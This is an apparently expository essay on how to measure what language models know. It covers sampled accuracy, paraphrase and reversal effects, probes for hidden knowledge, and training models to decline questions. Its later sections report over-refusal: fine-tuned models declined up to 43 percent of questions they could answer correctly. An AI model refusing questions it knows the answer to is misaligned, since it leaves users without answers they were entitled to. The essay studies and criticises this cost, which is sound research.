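| Model | Not encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded and known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

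Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models of 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts (25 to 33 percent in the paper's introduction, 26 to 34 percent in its results section). The smallest Gemma model failed mostly because it hadn't encoded the facts.

Obscure facts were much harder to recall than famous ones, even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of these encoded facts, it recalled 84.6 percent of the famous ones without reasoning but only 63.3 percent of the obscure ones.

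When allowed to reason, models trained to do so recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but less than 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions didn't require a chain of inferences, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach what it has already stored. That seems right, and it is a reason to let models reason before we judge what they know, just as we credit people with knowing facts that take them a moment to remember.

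The researchers also say that phrasing was not a factor in their results. They ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences in pass rates between the article-like and conversational questions. But pass rates can stay the same while many individual verdicts change, as they did for GPT-4.1 in the study by Faghih and colleagues. The tests therefore don't show whether rewording changed the verdict on particular facts.

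### The cost of requiring every wording

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* defends its threshold and number of answers in its appendices. With thresholds as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and more than a tenth of the facts were known only with reasoning. With eight answers per question, the share of facts that passed any given question was stable to within about half a percentage point.

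The verdicts on individual facts can be unstable even when the share is stable. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering each of the four questions correctly. With unlimited draws, the fact would pass all four, because 0.6 is above the threshold. With eight draws per question, it would pass any one question 59 percent of the time. If the draws are independent, it would pass all four only about 12 percent of the time (0.59⁴ ≈ 0.12).

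The next table extends this to other values of p and to two looser rules.

| Chance of a correct answer on every question, p | Passes at least one of four | Passes at least three of four | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 47% | 12% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The wording makes no difference in any row, since p is the same for every question. A model with p = 0.6 would still look fragile, because random variation alone would often make it pass some questions and fail others. It could easily answer correctly four times out of eight on one wording and six times out of eight on another.

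This could account for part of the gap between encoded and known facts, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as encoded but must pass all four others for it to count as known. If the model had a 0.6 chance of passing each of the six tests, the fact would count as encoded 84 percent of the time and known 13 percent of the time. It would count as "encoded but not known" 73 percent of the time, even though the model did equally well with and without the article.

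At a p of 0.9, the same thing would happen only 2 percent of the time, so the size of the effect depends on how many facts have a p near the middle of the range. More draws would make the effect smaller.

Every extra wording also adds a chance of a bad paraphrase or a grading error. People who checked some of the SimpleQA paraphrases used by Faghih and colleagues disagreed with the automatic checks in about 3 percent of cases. If each of eight paraphrases had a 3 percent chance of changing the question's meaning, 22 percent of questions would have at least one that did. Under a rule that requires every wording to pass, one bad paraphrase can get a known fact labeled unknown.

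### Whether a reversed question tests the same fact

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't give A when asked about B. They called this the *reversal curse*. A model might correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the famous band that played its first gig there.

Most of the WikiProfile models had this problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions on 74 percent. It passed all four on about 65 percent, so dropping the reversed questions would cut its recall failures by about half, from 35 to 17 percent of encoded facts.

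A good argument for including them is that "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" is a single fact, whether a question asks for the venue or the band. Someone who understands the sentence should see that it answers both questions.

But one answer can be much harder to produce than the other. People who learn French vocabulary by translating it into English often struggle to translate the same words back. Most teachers would say these students know what the French words mean but can't always recall them when given the English.

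Calderon and colleagues found something similar when they gave the models four options to choose from. Reversed questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and that the failure is in recalling it.

The multiple-choice results support the second part of that conclusion better than the first. A model that had stored the link in only one direction could still find the right band by checking where each of the listed bands first played. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting a model generate possible bands and check them. With reasoning, GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

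Some reversed questions also include extra information. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but many other films may have too, so a question that starts from the festival has more than one possible answer. The researchers therefore added the name of the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could then answer correctly because it knew who directed the film, even if it didn't know where the film premiered.

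A model that fails a reversed question may therefore still know the fact. In everyday language, we can say that it knows where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. Researchers could label the two directions separately, so that users would also know which kind of question the model is likely to get right.

### Some, most or all wordings

For direct questions, researchers have to decide how many wordings a model must get right to count as knowing a fact. The usual fill-in-the-blank test requires only one. Fierro and colleagues noticed a double standard in research on editing the facts stored in models. Researchers often count a fact as known if the model gets one wording right, but they count an edit as successful only if the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is paraphrased.

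Faghih and colleagues defend a *some* rule for measuring what a model has stored. They argue that a model that gives the right answer under at least one wording has almost certainly learned the fact, because the chance of guessing correctly is tiny. But their example is the capital of France, and a model that always answers "Paris" gets that question right every time.

The *some* rule also becomes easier to pass with each added wording. In the table above, a model that is usually wrong under every wording (p = 0.4) still passes one of the four questions 53 percent of the time.

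*Hallucination-R1* (2026) concludes, more cautiously, that a model that fails after a paraphrase may have the knowledge but be unable to give a stable answer. One correct answer is enough to support this conclusion, at least when the answer is hard to guess. But it is weak evidence that the model knows the fact, because the next person to ask may use a wording that the model gets wrong.

An *all* rule protects that person, and it fits the strict version of safety, because an ordinary rewording is a nearby case in which the model could easily have been wrong. But researchers can always add another wording, and each one makes the rule harder to pass, just as extra draws do when every answer must be correct. Whether the model knew the fact would then depend on how many paraphrases the researchers wrote.

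People wouldn't pass a very strict *all* rule either. Someone who knows when Elizabeth I died may hesitate if the question contains a double negative or an unfamiliar word. Other rewordings require knowing more than the original fact. "When did the last Tudor monarch die?" has the same answer, but answering it also requires knowing that Elizabeth was the last Tudor.

A *most* rule seems the best of the three for deciding what a model knows. It tolerates an occasional failure on an odd wording, as Pritchard's version of safety does, and it is much less sensitive to noise than an *all* rule. But it requires a sensible choice of wordings. Jacomy and Borra's 32 prompts, for example, are so alike that they are closer to one wording with small variations than to 32 different ways of asking. Weighting each wording by how often people use it would be fairest.

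Even then, a model could pass under the wordings that most people use and regularly fail one group of users. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect, cultural background and fluency. A developer who needs the model to work for everyone should therefore check each common wording separately, even if the model knows the fact by the *most* rule.

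Under that rule, the model that answered "Hamburg" could still know the capital of Germany. Few people would ask for "the city which is the capital of Germany", and one failure on an awkward sentence would matter little if the model answered "Berlin" under common wordings.

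## Facts a model can recognise but does not produce

Any threshold rule will label a fact unknown if the model gives wrong answers under every common wording. But a low score might not rule out knowledge, since people often know things they fail to say.

In Colin Radford's 1966 quiz case, a man answers "1603" while thinking he is guessing, and he may know more than he realises. According to *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, the standard reply is that this isn't a clear case of knowledge.

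In another version, it is harder to deny that Kate knows the date. She has memorised it for a history test, but just as she reads the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", feeling that she is only guessing. If she had written "1601" instead, she would have been wrong, but she would probably have remembered the right date once she calmed down, and most people would say that she had known it all along.

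Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows of a language, from *performance*, how they use it on a particular occasion. Sampled accuracy measures performance. If a language model can be in Kate's position, it can know a fact without having high sampled accuracy on it.

### Ranking answers instead of generating them

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models store facts that they don't express. SliCK, an earlier method from work Zorik Gekhman also led, labels a fact Unknown if the right answer never appears in 170 attempts. *Inside-Out* allows that a model may know such a fact.

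The researchers collect many plausible answers to a question, use information from the model to give each one a score, and check whether the right answers score higher than the wrong ones. Their measure of knowledge is

K = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Here q is the question, a is a correct answer, b is an incorrect one and S is the scoring method. Ω is the set of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The sum counts the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, so K is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and the researchers call a K of 1 full knowledge. The complete definition also averages over paraphrases of the question, but the researchers used only one wording because the experiments already needed a lot of resources.

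The result depends on the scoring method, and they compared four:

- **Probability**: the chance that the model generates the answer.
- **Length-adjusted probability**: the same, corrected so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.
- **P(True)**: the probability that the model calls the answer correct when someone shows it the question and the answer.
- **Probe**: a simple linear classifier that estimates whether the answer is correct from the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the question and answer.

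Three of these methods use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe ranks answers better than all three.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three of the methods scored six candidate answers with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024.

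| Candidate | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers K to 2/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. Given the probabilities it assigns, the model would answer correctly only about once in a hundred tries. It would almost always fail a rule that requires seven correct answers out of ten, even though it fully knows the answer by the probe's ranking.

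"Full knowledge" seems too strong here. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 percent chance of being correct, so it would have classified all six answers as wrong if applied to each one separately. K does not reflect this because it depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. A shortcut that favours answers sharing the word "Volvo" with the question would also get all eight pairs right, since both correct answers contain it.

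### Right answers that never appeared in a thousand tries

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights): Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The researchers chose questions about people's spouses, books' authors, musicians' record labels and products' makers because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, they drew one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another model graded them. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it to the candidates by hand.

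The probe had a higher average K than any other method for every model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 percent, equivalent to an increase from 0.5 to 0.7, for example. It ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure drops to 7.2 percent if we count only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

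Random ordering can't explain this. The models gave more than 200 different answers to the average question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 0.5 percent of the time.

The models produced a correct answer at least once on 44 percent of the questions, but the probe's top choice among the sampled answers was correct on only 24 percent. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe did not rank first were guesses. One correct answer in a thousand samples can therefore be weaker evidence of knowledge than a high probe ranking for a correct answer the model never produced.

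### What a trained probe can show

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on answers that they had already marked as correct or incorrect. To prevent it from learning the tested facts from those labels, they used 2,000 training questions that were not in the test, and removed overlapping names from the questions about spouses. A linear classifier cannot learn from other people's marriages whom a particular person married, so that information must come from the model.

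It's harder to show that the probe detects correctness rather than something that usually accompanies it. If the wrong answers in its training had been obviously made up, it might have learned only to prefer answers to which the model assigns a high probability. The researchers therefore used wrong answers the model had generated. They also trained the probe only on questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the alternatives would have caused these problems.

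A preference for likely answers couldn't explain the 9 percent, because the model gave those right answers extremely low probabilities. A preference for real, well-known names might explain some of it, since some of the samples may have been garbled or invented. To check this, researchers could take the right answer from a different question, such as the name of another person's spouse, add it to the samples, and see how often the probe ranks it first.

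In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show how much question difficulty can matter. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that used another model's hidden states did about as well as those that used the model's own, largely because the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions. Where the models disagreed, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in maths. These results are a good reason to doubt many reports that models know whether they are right, but they have less force against *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question.

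The most serious alternative explanation is that the probe detects association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly associated with him. In two models from 2024, the internal processing behind such errors looked much like that behind correct answers. With Llama 3, methods for detecting errors scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, where chance is 0.5, but 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that had little to do with the subject of the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly concludes that the internal signs of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles the training text.

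A probe might rank an actor's husband first because their names often appear together, without any information that they are married. But her co-stars' names often appear with hers too, and the model would probably have given some of them as wrong answers. The probe would have had to rank the husband above those co-stars as well, so names appearing together is unlikely to explain every case.

Different probes can also give different results about which facts a model has stored. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used three methods to look for the right answer inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They studied questions where the model did not rank the first token of the right answer highest. They counted the answer as readable if, in the middle layers, its first token scored higher than those of other answers of the same type, such as other cities.

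Depending on the model and method, the right answer was readable in 23 to 43 percent of these failures. A control probe trained on random labels found it in only 10 to 15 percent, so the methods detected something real. But all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of the failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 13 percent, compared with about 5 percent expected from unrelated methods. Whether a model "knows" a particular answer in this sense therefore often depends on which method is used. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating their measure as a belief.

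### Whether the information guides anything

Even perfectly readable information may not be knowledge. A tree's rings record its age, and anyone can learn to count them, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. If beliefs are states that help explain what a system does, information in a model counts as a belief only if it can affect the model's responses.

P(True) is better evidence than the probe in this respect, because it uses the model's own response to a question about the answer. It ranked answers better than the two measures of generation in every test, so these models could recognise some right answers that they were unlikely to produce. Similarly, people often do better on a multiple-choice test than when they have to write the answer themselves.

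The 40 percent gap is between the probe and the best of the other methods Gekhman and colleagues tested, which included P(True). It therefore reflects information that affected neither what the models said nor how they judged a proposed answer. That makes this information the weakest candidate for knowledge in the study, although another prompt might have brought some of it out.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) looked for knowledge without a probe. People who can't recall a word often recover it when they hear its first sound. The researchers likewise gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and left out questions whose answer was a single token. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, and 40 to 50 percent for the largest models.

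A hint also gives away part of the answer. Anyone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, the researchers also gave four of the models the start of a wrong answer of the same type, such as "L" for London, to which the model had given about the same probability as the right start. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's leading candidates. The models continued more confidently from the right start 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

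This is modest evidence of recognition. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and did no better than chance on the rest, these figures would mean it recognised the right start on 20 to 33 percent of the questions. In a further test with 36 possible first characters, Llama 3.1 8B was usually more confident after the right one than after most others, but less confident than after the start of its own wrong answer.

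The comparison between the correct answer and the model's own wrong answer matters most for knowledge. Someone with a word on the tip of their tongue usually accepts it at once when they hear it and gives up their wrong guess. A model that prefers "Paris" to "London" but still prefers its own answer, say "Rome", to "Paris" has some information about the host city, but it would be odd to say it knows the answer is Paris.

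### Confident errors about facts a model can recall

The clearest cases of a model knowing a fact but failing to answer correctly involve facts that it produces in other settings. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, with both greedy decoding and sampling. They then added a short introduction before each question. In one, the speaker asks in a childlike tone for help with a big school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test that they only need to pass, with Alice reading out the questions and Bob answering.

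Some answers were now wrong, and the researchers measured how certain the model was of them, for example from the probability of the first token. They set a cut-off at the certainty level that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were above it.

The cut-off for Mistral 7B with the childlike introduction was a probability of only 0.5. But in the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. A model that gives a wrong first token with a probability of 0.9 will rarely produce the right answer in ten tries, even if it answers correctly ten times out of ten when asked plainly.

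The confident errors were also too consistent to be noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27 percent, compared with about 4 percent for same-sized random sets of errors.

The story about Alice and Bob is a questionable test, because it describes Bob as the weaker student and most students as getting at most three out of four questions right. A model that writes a wrong answer for Bob may still know the right one and be portraying a weak student. A wrong answer after the childlike introduction can't be explained this way, since the speaker simply asks for help.

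If a model answers a plain question correctly every time but gets it wrong when a child asks, the error is a reason to say that its knowledge is less safe than it looked, since someone could easily have asked in that way. It is still a poor reason to say that the model doesn't know the fact. As with paraphrases, how much the error matters depends on how many ordinary contexts cause it.

In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether stored facts could help a model correct its errors. They sorted the errors by whether the model could answer the question correctly when asked directly. They then used *steering*, which adjusts the model's hidden states in a direction meant to make its answers more factual. This corrected up to 22 percent of the errors on facts that the model could otherwise recall, but less than 8 percent of the errors on other facts. The difference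 suggests that stored information can affect what a model says, but it doesn't show this for facts that the model never produces.

These studies mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Simhi and Itzhak's team found similar certainty in the errors of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 72 billion. They counted wrong answers where the model had given a combined probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer. These made up 16 percent of the errors in the smallest models and 47 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers conclude that larger models more often give wrong answers to questions whose answers they know.

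Most of these cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. In about 80 percent of them, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer and then continued with something else, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model associated the question with Smith. The cases in which it chose a different first token made up only 3 to 10 percent of all errors, though they also became more common in larger models.

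Some of those errors come from greedy decoding. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the tokens that could begin it had a combined probability of about 0.5. But that probability was split between "Saint", "St" and others, so greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had a probability of 0.31. Repeated sampling would often have started with one of the right tokens. In such cases, sampled accuracy is a better guide to what the model knows than the greedy answer.

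Even rare correct answers can be a sign of stored knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its occasional correct answers can make it recall those facts reliably. If the answers are hard to guess, this is good evidence that the model had already stored the facts, but rewarding a lucky guess would also make the model repeat it. The method needs some correct answers to reward, so it couldn't be used directly on the facts in *Inside-Out* for which the model never gave the correct answer in a thousand tries.

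## Training models to admit ignorance with sampled labels

Developers want a model to answer when it knows and to say "I don't know" when it doesn't. Training it to do this takes examples of both, and the examples must fit the particular model because different models have learned different facts. Developers can create them easily by sampling the model's answers to each question and using its accuracy to decide whether the training example should be an answer or a refusal.

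### From labels to training examples

The basic method has four steps:

1. Label each question "known" or "unknown" for the model, using one of the threshold rules.
2. For each known question, keep one of the model's own correct answers.
3. For each unknown question, write a standard refusal such as "I don't know".
4. Train the model further on these questions and responses, which developers call *fine-tuning*.

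Fine-tuning makes each target response more probable after its question. Researchers hope the model will also learn a general rule, such as declining whenever it has little information about the subject. But it could learn a shallower rule, such as declining questions that mention obscure films, so researchers also test it on other kinds of questions.

Yang, Chern and colleagues tried several versions on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 2023. They took 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a pool in which the model's greedy answers were right half the time. The simplest version used their one-of-ten threshold. Another dropped the threshold and turned each question's ten sampled answers into ten training examples. It kept the correct answers and replaced each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with seven correct samples produced seven answers and three refusals.

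They compared each trained model with the original using three scores:

- **Prudence**: of the questions that neither model answered correctly, the share that the trained model declined.
- **Over-conservativeness**: of the questions that the original model answered correctly, the share that the trained model declined.
- **Honesty**: ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that never declines to answer has an honesty score of 50 percent, and so does one that always declines, because its perfect prudence score is offset by the worst possible over-conservativeness score. The table gives the results on TriviaQA, in percent.

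| Version | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Original model, with a prompt that allows declining | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Trained with the one-of-ten threshold | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Same threshold, with confidence stated in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Trained with per-sample labels | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

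Per-sample labels gave the best honesty score, but the model then refused almost 16 percent of the questions it used to get right. Those refusals made up about 12 percent of all test questions. Accuracy fell by only 5 points because it also includes newly correct answers and responses that apologise but still give the right answer.

Yang, Chern and colleagues attribute the better honesty scores to the finer information in the training data. I suspect that part

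 of the gain comes from a stricter threshold in disguise. They tested the models with greedy decoding. A model that has learned to answer a question 30 percent of the time and refuse it 70 percent of the time will then always refuse, so the dividing line is nearer to 0.5 than to 0.1. It could even be higher, because the refusals all begin the same way and the answers don't. If 40 percent of the probability is on "I apologize" and the rest is split evenly between "Elizabeth" and "She", greedy decoding produces a refusal. A fairer comparison would give the simple method a higher threshold too. When the researchers raised it, the model became both more prudent and more conservative.

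The training carried over unevenly to other questions. To test the models on facts they would not know, the researchers asked who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023. The model trained with the threshold declined 34 percent of these questions, and the one trained with per-sample labels declined 86 percent. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model could answer, the two models declined 8 and 9 percent, respectively.

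The training worked much less well on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random will be correct at least once in ten tries 94 percent of the time, so a rule that requires only one correct answer in ten labels almost every question "known". After per-sample training on TriviaQA, the model declined fewer than 10 percent of the questions it couldn't answer on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Adding just 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised that share to 79 percent, but the model then also declined 45 percent of the questions it used to get right, and its accuracy fell from 50 to 34 percent.

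### Strict labels and too many refusals

Cheng and colleagues used the much stricter ten-of-ten rule with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and about 79,000 TriviaQA questions. After fine-tuning, the model declined 84 percent of the test questions labelled "unknown", but also 43 percent of those labelled "known". It correctly answered 29 percent of all the questions, compared with 37 percent when the researchers told the original model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know.

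The strict rule probably contributed to this, because it can assign refusals to questions the model nearly always answers correctly. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the training with different thresholds, higher thresholds produced fewer correct answers and more refusals of unknown questions.

Unnecessary refusals became less frequent with *preference training*, which shows the model two responses to the same question and makes one more probable relative to the other. The researchers fine-tuned a model on half of the questions and sampled its responses to the other half. The preferred response was a correct answer over a refusal on known questions, and a refusal over a wrong answer on unknown questions. The pairs for known questions directly penalize refusals, whereas fine-tuning on those questions only shows the model what to say.

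The table shows the results as percentages of all the test questions. "Truthful" is the sum of the other two columns.

| Method | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.7 |
| Preference training | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 |

Preference training did better than fine-tuning on TriviaQA but worse on Natural Questions, where it scored 66.5 percent for truthfulness against 69.9 percent. It had made the model more likely to answer, which helps when the model knows most of the answers. This hurt on Natural Questions because the rule labelled three quarters of the questions there "unknown". The better method therefore depends partly on which questions people will ask.

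### A similar step in Llama 3

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar step in training Llama 3. Developers took a passage from the model's original training text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They sampled several responses to the question from Llama 3, then used the model to grade how informative each response was and whether it was correct according to the passage. If the responses were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training example.

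Checking for informativeness separates confident errors from vague replies. The training text serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one. But if a passage is wrong, a model that learned the correct fact elsewhere could be trained to refuse the question. Meta acknowledges that the training text is sometimes wrong or contradictory, and it collected a small set of separately labelled examples on sensitive topics where this is common.

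The Llama 2 results and the Llama 3 procedure are now old. They are still useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how often a current model refuses unnecessarily. The questions that need refusals have also changed. Frontier models from 2025 had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so an "unknown" label on such a fact is now more likely to mean that the model failed to recall the fact than that it never stored it.

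### Teaching the answer instead

A developer could train a model on the correct answer to an unknown question rather than on a refusal. Gekhman and colleagues tested how this affects the facts a model already knows. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size, each drawn from one SliCK category, and tested it on other questions. The table gives its accuracy in percent, both when they stopped training at the best point and when they continued until the model had learned every example.

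| Training examples | All questions, stopped early | All questions, full training | HighlyKnown questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown questions, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

MaybeKnown examples, which the model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, helped most. They raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions to 70 percent, compared with 60 percent after training on HighlyKnown examples. Strict threshold rules would label many of these questions "unknown" and replace the most useful examples with refusals.

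Unknown examples did most of their damage late in training, because the model learned them slowly. Across mixtures of known and unknown examples, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy by roughly as much as learning a known one raised it. The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern on question types that weren't in the training data.

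They also tried replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", in a training set where half the examples were unknown. This prevented the late drop in accuracy. With early stopping, the model answered 59 percent of the test questions and got 62 percent of those right. When trained on the real answers, it answered every question and got 43 percent right.

The refusals look less impressive when the results are measured as a share of all questions. Correct answers fell from 43 to 36 percent, while wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent. This is still a good tradeoff for most purposes, since it is worth making whenever a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

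### Why new facts displace old ones

In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues reproduced this damage in newer models and tried to explain it. Many researchers had suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model the habit of answering when it doesn't know. Two other possible explanations were that the model runs out of capacity to store facts and that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

In the experiment with invented places, learning a million places with city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while learning a million places named with random codes lowered it by at most 4. A habit of answering would not explain this difference, because the model learns to answer questions about both kinds of place. A lack of room would not explain it either, because a million facts should then lower accuracy sharply whatever the names look like.

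The researchers also made names that were only partly city-like, by replacing one or two fragments of each with pieces of code. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 10.3 points for fully city-like names, 7.2 with one fragment replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for pure codes. Before this training, the more city-like names already had internal representations in the model that were closer to those of real cities.

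Their mathematical account treats the model's memory as a table of associations. Each subject has a key, k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has a direction, u_y. For a small training step on a new fact with answer a, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the training step size, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how much two lists of numbers point the same way. Learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two cities' keys are similar. If a random code replaces Bergadena, the last factor is close to zero and the score for Milan hardly changes.

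This is strong evidence about why models forget facts, but weaker evidence about why they make up answers to questions they could never answer, because the experiments measured accuracy on facts the models had known. Training on unknown facts could still make a model more likely to guess about unfamiliar subjects, and examples of refusals might still be the best remedy.

### Predicting sampled accuracy directly

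A refusal doesn't show whether a model never gets a question right or gets it right six times in ten. Ni and colleagues keep this information by training the model to predict its sampled accuracy as a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model produces the score before it answers, so a developer can use it to decide whether the model should answer, decline or look the answer up.

They train the predictor to minimise the average squared error:

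loss = (1/N) × Σ (ĉ − c)²

where ĉ is the predicted score, c is the target for that question and N is the number of questions. If many similar questions have different targets, the prediction with the smallest loss is their average. The noise in a single set of 20 answers therefore tends to cancel out over the whole training set, whereas a threshold rule turns the same noise into wrong labels.

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key for every question, and keys are expensive. Ni and colleagues need fewer of them because they train in two stages. In the first stage, the target is the share of the 20 sampled answers that agree in meaning with the model's greedy answer. Computing this share requires no answer key. In the second stage, the target is the share of sampled answers that are correct, on a much smaller set of questions.

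They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, using more than 560,000 questions for the first stage. The table shows how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Questions with an answer key | Same collections as the training questions | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 answers, no training | 0 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
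| Training on accuracy only | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Agreement first, then accuracy | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Training on accuracy only | over 560,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Two-stage training with 1,000 questions that had answer keys performed nearly as well as training with 560 times as many. The second stage was essential for some questions. On one collection, where answering requires combining several facts, agreement among the model's answers scored only 0.55, barely better than chance, so the model must often have repeated wrong answers as consistently as right ones. Second-stage training on the 1,000 questions with answer keys raised the score to 0.82.

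These figures measure ranking, so a model could do well even if all its scores were too high. Anyone who wants to treat a score of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance of being right needs to check calibration separately. Ni and colleagues also tested yes-or-no decisions, but they chose the cut-off using a sample of each test set. A developer may not have such a sample for real users' questions.

### Rewards that make declining worthwhile

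All these methods first collect the model's answers, then train on them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead produces new responses throughout training, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Developers can set the reward for declining without deciding in advance which questions the model should decline.

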